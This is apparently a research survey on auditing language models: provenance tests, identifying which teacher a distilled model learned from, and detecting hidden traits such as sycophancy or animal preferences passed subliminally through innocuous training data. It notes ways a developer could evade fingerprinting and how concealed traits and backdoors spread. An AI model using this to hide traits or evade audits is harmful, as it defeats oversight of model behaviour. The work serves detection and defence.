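A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the simple test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different sets of activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results across the 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread about as evenly as valid p-values would be. It also works between models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in Llama 3.2 3B.

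### Comparing replies with control models

An auditor who can see only a model's replies has to look for similarities between its behavior and that of a possible parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send both models thousands of short random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. They count how often the two models choose the same next token, then compare the suspect model in the same way with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

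Researchers tried this test on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The first figure is the test's precision, which, unlike a false positive rate, depends on how many derived models the collection contains. Precision also depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55 percent in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent in a more varied one. Using more prompts didn't always help, because it made slight similarities between unrelated models statistically significant.

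*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* includes a clear example of how this approach can go wrong. Its researchers applied the same measure to Pythia-1.4B and several other models:

| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Derived from it? | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| A chat fine-tune | Yes | 82.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped, a separate training run on similar data | No | 79.8% |
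| A fine-tune on software documentation | Yes | 77.1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-2 | No | 64.5% |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | No | 54.5% |

The separately trained model agreed with Pythia-1.4B more often than one of Pythia-1.4B's real descendants did. With the original set of controls, the test would have classified it as a relative, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The null hypothesis was that the two models are no more alike than the controls are, which was indeed false. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader objection that naming the most similar candidate comes with no rigorous guarantee about errors.

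Distillation might produce a positive result without any shared weights, because a student that has learned to write like its teacher should agree with it more often. Nikolić and colleagues did not measure how often their test would mistake such a student for a fine-tuned copy. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that also needs only text from the suspect, but uses the source model's logits to construct the prompts. It assumes that the suspect's developer doesn't detect those prompts and alter the answers.

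### Using the order of the training data

Language models memorize texts from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses this to test whether a suspect model descends from a base model. The base model's developer measures how well the suspect model predicts each of many texts from the base model's training data, and subtracts the score of an unrelated reference model to correct for texts that are easy to predict. The developer then computes the rank correlation between the results and the order in which the base model was trained on the texts.

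Developers normally shuffle their training data. If the suspect has no connection to the base model's training run, the order is random as far as the suspect is concerned, and the p-value is exact whatever the texts contain. With n texts and a correlation of ρ, the test statistic is about

z ≈ ρ√n.

The correlations in the experiments were small, between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.005, 10,000 texts give z = 0.5, which is too weak to be useful, while a million texts give z = 5, or a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

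The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six, and fine-tuning had badly damaged the ability of three of those six to predict ordinary text. Six models with no connection to the tested Pythia runs all had p-values above 0.1. In the Pythia-1.4B case, the test correctly gave a high p-value, 0.96, for the separate run. It also revealed that a widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of the data than the one documented.

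The test is easier with the suspect model's token probabilities, but its replies can be enough. Sampling one next token for each of 3 million text openings gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B. The researchers estimated that a full test would cost about $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. The test also requires the order of the training data, which is harder to get. This order is public for Pythia and OLMo, but for most base models only the developer has it. The researchers suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

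A positive result doesn't strictly prove shared weights. A model's text carries a faint trace of the order of its training data, and a student trained on an enormous amount of that text might pick up some of the trace. In a separate experiment, the researchers detected the order from text alone, with a typical p-value of 0.002 for 6.4 million tokens from a Pythia model. They didn't test distilled students whose base model differed from the teacher's, so it is unknown whether the effect would be large enough to matter.

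### From common descent to a trait

If the assistant and the rival's model share a base model, hidden transfer becomes more plausible, but so does the innocent explanation that both inherited the flattery from the base. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent model from a sibling. The lineage-tree method mentioned at the start aims to recover the direction of descent from the rise in a model's log-likelihood on its fine-tuning data. Even a correct family tree would only show where the weights came from, so the auditor should also measure flattery in the shared base model. If the base flatters as much as the assistant does, the rival's replies are hardly needed to explain the assistant's flattery.

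A tiny p-value also doesn't mean that the two models are close enough for a trait to pass easily. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, Pythia models with the same starting weights count as related even if they were trained on data in a different order. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, that difference alone sharply weakened transfer.

If the models are unrelated, the assistant could still have learned its flattery from replies that openly flatter users, which requires no shared weights.

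## Naming the teacher of QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

A student can pick up a teacher's habits of phrasing even if the two models share no weights. Some of these habits are easy to spot. When Rawat and colleagues gave 200 math problems to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it put numbered "Step" headings in every answer, about seven in each. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview used the phrase "I've got this problem" in 35 of its 200 answers. An auditor could look for such habits in a suspect model to identify its teacher, but would have to rule out that they came from the base model or the subject matter.

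Much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek also trained and published six smaller models, which started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and were trained on R1's outputs. These models are good test cases because their teacher is known. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, is a harder case because its training data are not public.

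### Recognizing the teacher from the student alone

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that comparing a student's text with each candidate teacher's barely helps to identify the teacher. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each on the outputs of one of five larger models, then tried to recover the teacher from the student's summaries, answers and responses to instructions. Text similarity gave an AUROC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the candidate that best predicted the student's text was also unreliable. Gemma, for example, gave especially low probabilities to film-review summaries by its own student.

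Grammar was a better clue. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house" became determiner, adjective, noun. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text, trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by these patterns, and applied it to the students' text. Its accuracy was 51 to 71 percent on seven datasets, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Using word sequences instead gave 44 to 68 percent, but did slightly better than grammar on general instructions.

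An auditor who has the student's weights can also design the inputs. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this for image models in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. They trained a generator to make images that the student classifies with high confidence, gave them to the student and each candidate teacher, and picked the teacher whose outputs were closest to the student's. With 100 images, accuracy was 87 to 89 percent among four candidates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 75 to 79 percent among three candidates on the larger ImageNet. They also tested ten public text-to-image models with three candidate teachers, and identified the correct teacher for all ten by comparing the pictures that the models produced from an empty prompt.

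The method works only if the teacher's outputs strongly influence the student's training. Developers usually train a distilled image classifier on both the teacher's outputs and the true labels. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, the student could end up no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model with the student's architecture. Shi and colleagues left language models to future work.

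*Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for inherited habits inside language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers recorded which experts handle which subjects and which experts tend to work together. If a model has no experts, or the auditor can't see inside it, the auditor can train a mixture-of-experts model to imitate its replies and examine this proxy instead. The researchers trained their proxies on replies to only 280 prompts.

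The task was easy. For each of nine datasets in code, math, science and riddles, the researchers trained one student with R1's outputs and one without, and the test had to pick the one that had learned from R1. It was right on eight of the nine pairs, which was reported as 94 percent accuracy because that figure is an average over the four subjects. It was right on all nine when it used proxies for the students as well as for R1. A classifier that looked only at the style of the replies got seven right. Because R1 was the only teacher, a test that recognized step-by-step reasoning from any model might have scored just as well.

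All three tests return one of the candidate teachers they are given, even if the real teacher isn't among them. Chen and Du object that ranking candidates doesn't give a false positive rate for a particular teacher and suspect. Their own test does, but they assume that the auditor has the actual questions from the suspect's training data.

### Subtracting what an earlier model already knew

Rawat and colleagues assume instead that the auditor has an earlier checkpoint from the suspect's own line of development. This is the reference model R. The auditor sends prompts x₁ to x_N to each candidate teacher T and collects its replies yᵢ = T(xᵢ). If ℓ_M(y) is the average log-probability per token that model M gives to the reply y, the score of candidate T for a suspect S is

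A(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ℓ_S(yᵢ) − ℓ_R(yᵢ)].

The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher. Without the second term, this would be an ordinary membership score.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that candidate A writes plain textbook solutions and candidate B writes long, hesitant reasoning full of corrections. The suspect learned from B:

| Candidate | Log-probability under the suspect | Log-probability under the reference | Difference |
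|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| B | −0.90 | −1.30 | +0.40 |

Values closer to zero mean more likely text, so the raw likelihood is highest for A. But the reference model already predicted A's solutions almost equally well. Between the two checkpoints, B's tokens became about 49 percent more probable on average (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49) and A's only 2 percent, so the normalized score correctly identifies B.

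To test the method, the researchers trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, each on about 1,000 math solutions from Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students whose math had improved and added Gemma 3 27B to the candidate teachers as a decoy. The auditor did not know the training questions and used problems from a different dataset. The normalized score identified the correct teacher for all 19 students. The raw likelihood identified only two, which is worse than guessing, and the best of the other methods identified nine. The normalized score still identified all 19 correctly when the auditor used programming prompts instead of math problems.

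The researchers saved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student after every 16 training examples. After only 32 examples, the correct teacher already ranked first, whichever of the three teachers had written them. The first checkpoint showed no detectable signal because the learning rate had started near zero, leaving the student almost unchanged.

The method also worked on models that other people had trained. Rawat and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek's six distilled models and on s1.1-32B, which academic researchers had trained on R1's reasoning. It ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers, including three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3, for all seven models on both sets of math problems.

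Most of the improvement seems to come from the subtraction rather than the choice of similarity measure. On one of the two problem sets, overlap in word sequences identified R1 for only a third of these models, but for all of them after the researchers subtracted the reference model's overlap with the same teacher text. This version needs only replies, so an auditor could use it on a closed model whose earlier version is still available.

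The p-values for the seven models are below 10⁻¹³⁷, but they rule out only luck in the choice of prompts. The null hypothesis is that R1 comes first at most one time in ten, as it would if all ten candidates were equally good matches. A model that learned from none of the ten would still resemble some of them more than others, so R1 could come first more often than that without being the teacher.

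### When the real teacher might be missing

An auditor making an accusation also needs the option of naming no teacher. Rawat and colleagues accept the top candidate only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold. They tested each of the 19 students on two sets of problems, with and without the true teacher among the candidates, for a total of 76 decisions. They got 63 right when they chose the threshold using students with other base models, but only 46 when they chose it using students of other teachers. Coin flips would get 38 right on average.

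Wrong identifications followed the same pattern. When the true teacher was removed, the full statistical test named a wrong teacher for none of the 19 students under the first scheme and for 5 under the second. The size of the lead depends heavily on the teacher. The test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning trace. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for the others.

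The same problem appeared with the real models. The threshold that worked best on the 19 controlled students produced only 15 correct decisions out of 28 about the seven models trained on R1's outputs. When the researchers instead set each model's threshold using the other six, 26 of the 28 decisions were correct, and no false accusation was statistically significant. An auditor therefore needs known students of the suspected teacher. The rival in the flattery dispute could make some by training a few small open models on its own replies. An outside auditor might find this harder to arrange.

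Several other conditions have to hold:

- **The auditor needs the reasoning traces.** When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, the test identified R1 for none of the seven models. Many closed reasoning models show users only an answer or a summary of the reasoning.
- **The reference model has to be similar enough.** For chat-tuned Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the chat-tuned reference with a raw text predictor reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero. For students of Llama 3.3, it made no difference.
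- **The teacher's prompt matters.** When Llama 3.3 wrote the training answers under special formatting instructions that the auditor didn't know, the test identified the teacher of only two of four students. Showing each candidate a few of the student's answers to imitate raised this to three.
- **The auditor needs token probabilities.** Both the suspect and the reference model have to score the candidates' replies.

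The rival can't meet the last condition because it sees only the assistant's replies. The rival would have its own reasoning traces, but if its customers received only final answers, the assistant could have learned only from those answers. Llama 3.3 is the closest case in the experiments. Its students were easy to match to it in a lineup, but its lead was usually too small to support an accusation.

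Rawat and colleagues also leave open whether the test would identify the writer, the rewriter or neither when one model writes the training text and another rewrites it.

### A test that needs only replies

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, removed the need for a reference model and token probabilities. Their test, SCOUT, returns to parts of speech:

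1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect and all candidates, and replaces the words in their replies with parts of speech.
2. For each candidate, the auditor averages how often every pattern of three to five tags occurs. This is the candidate's profile.
3. The auditor drops the 15 percent of patterns whose frequency differs least between candidates.
4. The auditor measures how far the suspect's replies are from each profile, subtracts the average distance of the other candidates' replies to the same prompts, and divides by the spread of those distances.

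Suppose the suspect's distance is 0.30 from A's profile and 0.34 from B's. The other candidates are on average 0.29 away from A and 0.45 away from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The scores are (0.30 − 0.29)/0.05 = +0.2 for A and (0.34 − 0.45)/0.05 = −2.2 for B. The suspect is closer to A than to B, but the other candidates are about as close to A as the suspect is. SCOUT picks B because the suspect is unusually close only to B.

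The researchers tested whether the teacher's style survives when other developers train a distilled model further. They collected 12 public models that had been built from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Ten were trained with rewards or self-play and no new text from R1, and the other two were trained on more of R1's text. The table shows how many of the 12 each test traced to R1, out of ten candidate teachers, on two sets of math problems and two sets of conversational prompts.

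| Test | Math 1 | Math 2 | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rawat and colleagues, original base model as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, R1-distilled parent as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A Mistral model asked to pick the teacher | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

A general-purpose language model could recognize R1's style from the math replies in almost every case, so the style must be fairly obvious there. In conversation, every test except SCOUT mostly failed. The later training wasn't the main reason, because Rawat and colleagues' test also missed both distilled parents on the first set of conversational prompts and one of them on the second.

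In the third row, the auditor uses a reference model from after the distillation, so subtracting its score removes the effect the auditor is looking for. This would be an easy mistake to make with a commercial model, because outsiders often don't know at which stage the developer used a teacher's text.

Jang and colleagues trained 19 new students on conversational replies from known teachers. The reference-based test detected 13 of them and SCOUT detected 15. The two methods differed more in false accusations. When the true teacher was removed and the threshold was set on students of other teachers, the reference-based test accused a wrong teacher in 12 of 19 cases and SCOUT in none. With only 19 cases, SCOUT's result is still compatible with a true false-accusation rate of up to about 15 percent.

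SCOUT can also separate the influence of two teachers. Dream-7B, which generates text differently from most language models, was trained on replies from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After this training, its style was closer to both, and it stayed closer in four later versions.

The main weakness is the list of candidates, since adding close relatives of the true teacher sharply reduced SCOUT's ability to pick the right one. In other experiments, none of the tested methods could detect the earlier teacher after further fine-tuning on new text. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it.

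### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their test to three cases in which the answer is unknown. QwQ-32B is the clearest of these because Alibaba had published a preview version that could serve as the reference. The preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March 2025. R1 ranked first among the candidates on both sets of math problems, well ahead of the second. The researchers take this as a sign that Alibaba may have trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs after releasing the preview.

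Alibaba could have rewarded the model for correct answers, and such training might lead to R1-like reasoning without any text from R1. The third row of the table gives some evidence against this explanation. The test attributed the change to R1 in at most three of the ten descendants that had further training without new R1 text, on either set of math problems. Picking randomly among ten candidates would give one on average. So training with rewards doesn't usually look like training on R1. But these models already wrote like R1, so they had less room to move in that direction. A better control would be a copy of the preview model that went through similar training without R1's text.

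The result for QwQ-32B looks like reasonably good evidence that R1's text, or something very similar, was in the training data, because the reference model is close, the release order is suitable and R1 has a large lead on both problem sets. Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that Alibaba collected the text from DeepSeek, because R1's reasoning circulates in public datasets. The candidates also didn't include any of R1's own students, whose text might produce a similar result.

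The other two results are much weaker. For R1 itself, the researchers used an older, much smaller DeepSeek model as the reference, and o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which have no suitable predecessor, they used GPT-2 XL, and the top candidates were R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview.

Taken literally, the second result would mean that OpenAI had trained on the outputs of Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues suggest that R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-OSS may instead resemble each other because all three learned from o1. The low rank of o1 doesn't rule this out. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, so the auditor can score only a summary, which makes o1 look like a worse match than it is.

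The researchers call the conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain and treat all three cases as preliminary. They validated the test mainly on students that had learned from a single teacher in their last stage of training. A large commercial model may have had several teachers at several stages, and some of those teachers may have learned from one another.

### The special characters in o1's text

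Rawat and colleagues found another possible clue for o1 and o3 in special characters such as bullet points and mathematical symbols. Text can include these characters directly, as Unicode, or replace each one with a code made of plain ASCII characters. The researchers measured the suspect's loss on both versions of o1's outputs, subtracting the reference model's loss as before. The gap is the ASCII result minus the Unicode result. A positive gap means the suspect's training since the reference model favored o1's original characters over the codes.

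They trained four small students on o1's text and compared them with nine Llama and Gemma models that they didn't expect to have learned from o1:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Four students of o1 | +0.057 to +0.073 |
| Four Llama controls | −0.008 to +0.001 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat version | +0.037 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version and base model | +0.007 each |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model | +0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | −0.073 |
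| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-2 XL as reference | +0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS-20B as reference | +0.32 |

All four students had larger gaps than any control. But the gaps for the three Gemma 3 controls were also significantly above zero, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the 12B model, so Rawat and colleagues recommend looking at the size of the gap as well as its significance. Size isn't very reliable either, because the chat version of Gemma 2 9B has a gap as large as that of the strongest o1 student, but in the opposite direction. Models can apparently differ this much without being trained on o1's outputs.

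The gaps for R1 and GPT-OSS are far larger than those for the students known to have learned from o1. The larger gaps could reflect much more training on text like o1's. They could also come from the poor reference models, since replacing GPT-2 XL with GPT-OSS-20B reduced the gap for GPT-OSS-120B by more than half. The researchers used only 100 problems from one dataset and describe the signal as a cue that needs support from other evidence.

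### Which dispositions the teacher passed on

These tests are the strongest evidence so far of which model taught which, if the auditor has a good reference model or, for SCOUT, a sensible list of candidates. They don't require the teacher's company to prepare anything in advance, as a watermark does, or depend on memory of particular sentences, as the fresh-reply comparison does. SCOUT is the practical choice for the flattering assistant because anyone with accounts at both companies and a few competitors could collect the replies.

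A match would support the training claim but reveal little about flattery. The tests measure phrasing, mostly in worked mathematics, and two teachers with the same phrasing could treat users very differently. The reference-based test is also so sensitive that a match would reveal little about the amount of training. It identified the right teacher after 32 examples, while the owl experiments used 10,000 lists of numbers to pass on a preference. A developer could have used enough of the rival's text to leave a recognizable style but far too little to pass on a hidden trait.

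Style and traits can also change at different stages of training. In the 13 public training histories that Jang and colleagues examined, the teacher's style appeared with distillation and was still detectable after every later stage, including preference optimization. But in OLMo 3.1 32B, agreement with users rose sharply only at preference optimization, so finding GPT-4.1's style in that model wouldn't explain the rise.

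If the rival had a plain version and a flattering version of its model, the auditor could test for the trait more directly by treating them as separate candidates and seeing which one the assistant resembles more. But the two versions would be closely related, and SCOUT has trouble with closely related models. They might also differ in what they praise and when they give in, which a count of grammatical patterns could easily miss.

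Identifying the teacher is more useful for choosing the next experiment. If the assistant's replies suggest that the rival was the teacher, an auditor with access to the assistant's base model could train one copy of it on the rival's replies and another, as a control, on a different company's replies to the same prompts, then compare how much the two copies flatter users.

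## Reading an unknown trait from a student's weights or a teacher's data

Training copies of a base model on different companies' replies helps only if the auditor knows which behavior to compare. An auditor would likely check for flattery if users had complained about it, but may not think to check for a dislike of one political party. Three methods from late 2026 look for the trait without the auditor having to name it first. The weight lens infers it from the changes in a student's weights. STIFLE looks for what several students of one teacher have in common, and SALVE searches for a prompt that would explain the teacher's data.

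### The weight lens

A language model keeps a running internal vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Two matrices in each layer write these additions. If training has made a student favor owls, the changes to those matrices should write strongly along whatever direction represents "owl" in the base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* turns this idea into a test:

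1. For each candidate word w, the auditor runs the base model on four phrases that end in the word, such as "This is a cat", and averages the internal vectors at that word.
2. The auditor subtracts the average for the other candidates and scales the result to length 1. This is the word direction τ_w.
3. The auditor takes the student's LoRA update ΔW_m for each matrix m that writes to the running vector, and scores the word by

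s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖².

The score measures how strongly the update can write along the word's direction over all possible inputs, and the auditor can compute it without running the student.

The researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. They told teachers to love owls, cats, eagles, crimson, teal or purple, and trained five students per trait, each on 100,000 lists of numbers. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, a similar word came first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The lens also handled phrases such as "stained glass", and ranked the trait first for seven of the eight students whose trait was an art style or pattern.

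Asking the students worked less well than using the lens. The researchers gave each student 30 possible answers to a question about its favorite animal or color, and ranked them by how much their probability had risen from the base model. The trait ranked first for only 5 of the 30 students, because related answers, such as "hawk" for students with the eagle trait, often gained more. Comparing each student with students that had other traits raised this to 17. On the same lists, the lens got 25 right without this comparison.

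Direct questions can also fail because the student gives a nonsensical answer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal, yet mentioned the right animal in answers to everyday questions.

The lens ranks some word first for every student, even one that has acquired no trait. The researchers therefore trained ten neutral students on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt, to serve as controls. For each student, they measured how many standard deviations each word's score lay above its average in these controls, and took the largest value as the detection score. This score separated 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000 when the candidates were English words and 0.998 when they were the 30 answers. No neutral student crossed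 a threshold that caught 90 percent of the students with a trait, but with only ten controls, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 26 percent. An auditor would also have to reproduce the training recipe to make such controls.

### Love, hate and what the weights leave out

Loving owls and hating owls both involve owls, so another test checked whether the lens could distinguish the two traits. It compared 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson with 19 students of teachers that loved them. The subject was among the top three words for every student of a loving teacher. For students of hating teachers, it never reached the top ten and had a median rank of 1,033, while the top words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful".

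The researchers recovered some of the missing subjects by reading all 36 layers instead of nine and balancing the matrices so that none dominated the score. They then tried two kinds of search:

- **Phrases.** With candidates such as "love owl" and "hate owl", the correct phrase ranked first among 90 for 12 of the 19 students of loving teachers and 11 of the 19 students of hating ones. For 18 of the latter 19, "hate" plus the right subject beat "love" plus the right subject.
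- **One word at a time.** "Disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students of hating teachers, and for none of the neutral students or the 30 students in the main experiment. The researchers removed that direction from the other words, ranked them again and repeated this for 20 words. The sequence included the subject for 10 of the 19.

So the lens can detect an attitude as well as a subject, but an auditor might detect disgust in a model without learning what it is directed at.

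The readings from the weights also did not always match the students' behavior. Students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of their answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher (42 percent) and far more often than the original model (8 percent). Yet the lens showed "disgusting" in all the students of the cat-hating teacher. Students of teachers that hated owls or crimson behaved more as expected and rarely named these as favorites. A reading from the weights is therefore a reason to test for a behavior, but establishing that a student has the trait still requires the behavioral test.

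### STIFLE: what one teacher's students have in common

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, start from the teacher's data. They assume that an owl-loving teacher leaves roughly the same trace in everything it writes, whether number lists or news summaries, while the skills a student learns differ from task to task. Their method, STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), looks for the part of the training that stays the same across tasks.

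The auditor collects m datasets from one teacher, each on a different task, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. Let Δⱼ be the change in the weights produced by dataset j, and Δ̄ the average change. The scatter matrix S records how much the changes vary around that average:

S = (1/m) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ.

The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

An invented example with only two weights shows what S⁻¹ does. Suppose that one weight carries the trait and the other a skill, and that four datasets change them as follows:

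| Dataset | Change in the trait weight | Change in the skill weight |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.9 | 2 |
| Mineral names | 1.1 | 2 |
| Math solutions | 0.9 | 6 |
| News summaries | 1.1 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change, (1, 4), points mostly toward the skill. The two columns vary independently, so applying S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. The result, (100, 1), points almost entirely toward the trait. It would still do so if the skill component were larger. Doubling every number in the skill column would double the column's mean but quadruple its variance, so its entry in the last row would fall from 1 to 0.5.

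In a real model the auditor doesn't know which directions carry the trait and which carry skills, but the matrix applies the same correction in all directions at once. Egan and colleagues worked with nine updates of about 20 million numbers each. Nine updates can vary in at most eight independent directions, so S has no ordinary inverse. The researchers added a small constant to the diagonal of S and rearranged the calculation so that they only had to invert a nine-by-nine matrix.

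### When STIFLE should work

Egan and colleagues prove that û points close to the trait under three main assumptions:

- The trait enters every update with the same sign, and in more equal amounts than any shared skill.
- The amount of the trait doesn't rise or fall with the amount of any skill.
- The datasets vary enough that whatever is peculiar to each one cancels out in the average.

The inconsistency ρ of a direction is its variance divided by its squared mean. If the skills are at least as prominent in the average update as the trait, the share of û's squared length that points away from the trait is at most (ρ_trait/ρ_skill)², plus a small error. In the invented example, ρ is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill, so the bound is 0.16 percent plus that error.

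Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both the teacher and the base model for the students. The teacher was given a system prompt to love one of nine animals, then generated data for ten tasks, including code, math reasoning, news summaries, and lists of colors, minerals and first names. A judge model filtered out hints of the animal, such as the names Lionel and Leo in lists from the teacher prompted to love lions. Each student then trained on up to 10,000 of the remaining examples.

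To test the method on a student it had not used, the researchers computed û from nine tasks and edited the student of the tenth. If Δ is that student's update, the edited update is

Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û,

where α sets how much of the direction to remove. In every task, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference and kept the student's performance on the task. They did not measure performance for code.

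The same formula can reveal an unknown trait. With α between about 1 and 5, the animal preference came back and performance on the task dropped sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Beyond that, it wrote nonsense. An auditor could therefore increase α and look for a subject that keeps appearing in unrelated answers. The damaged model named the animal whether asked for its favorite or its least favorite, so this method reveals the subject but not whether the teacher liked it.

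STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. They also argue that its main failure, on traits that pass unevenly between tasks, is mostly harmless because students don't reliably inherit such traits. That seems too optimistic, because a deployed student can inherit a trait from a single dataset that transmits it. In their own data, students trained on news summaries showed the teacher's preference for whales in nearly 100 percent of answers but didn't pick up the preference for giraffes at all. Backdoors are also dangerous because they don't show everywhere, and Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work.

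Flattery might also violate the assumption about skills. Egan and colleagues consider sycophancy incidental to the skills developers want to distill, which is plausible for math and code. But a teacher probably flatters more in advice and conversation than in code. If so, the datasets that teach the most conversational skill would also contain the most flattery, and S⁻¹ would mix flattery with conversational skill.

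### SALVE: a prompt that explains the data

A system prompt gave the teacher its trait in most of these experiments. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* asks whether the data are enough to recover that prompt. Suppose the teacher answered queries x under a secret prompt s\*. For any other prompt s, the model's average loss on the teacher's replies is

L(s) = H + average over x of KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s)),

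where H, the randomness of the teacher's own replies, doesn't depend on s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and equals zero when s = s\*, so no prompt can predict the replies better on average than the one that produced them. This strictly holds for unlimited, unfiltered data, but it suggests a search for the prompt that best predicts the data.

Trying every possible prompt is hopeless. SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) uses a detour:

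1. It places 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would be and tunes them by gradient descent until the base model predicts the teacher's replies well. The model's weights don't change.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which translates the vectors into words.
3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, and keeps the four under which the model best predicts 256 of the teacher's replies.

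The researchers ran SALVE five times on number lists from each of four Qwen2.5-7B teachers, which had been prompted to express love for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the correct animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The model's loss on held-out replies was 0.523 without a prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teachers' actual prompts. The recovered prompts therefore achieved about three quarters of the reduction in loss that the actual prompts did.

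The closest earlier method, LARGO, identified the animal in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other searches never did. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, read examples of the data and proposed prompts. The same search succeeded in all five runs when the teacher used only numbers made of sixes and sevens, a pattern visible in the data. SALVE improves on having another model read the data when the trait isn't visible in the text.

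### Where SALVE finds a trait that the student lacks

SALVE also recovered prompts naming the animals from teachers' numbers that had given two Llama students almost no preference under the standard training recipe. The students did acquire the preferences when the researchers changed the recipe, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only its token embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens.

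The data contained the information, and the training recipe determined whether the student expressed it. SALVE can therefore warn a developer about a dataset before anyone trains on it, but a positive result shows an auditor only what a student could learn from the data, and the actual student may have learned none of it.

SALVE's results matched the students' behavior more closely when the data was mixed. The researchers replaced a growing share of the 10,000 lists with random numbers or with lists from an unbiased teacher. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same mixture at which students began to prefer it. Blending a teacher's text with other sources would therefore not automatically hide the trait.

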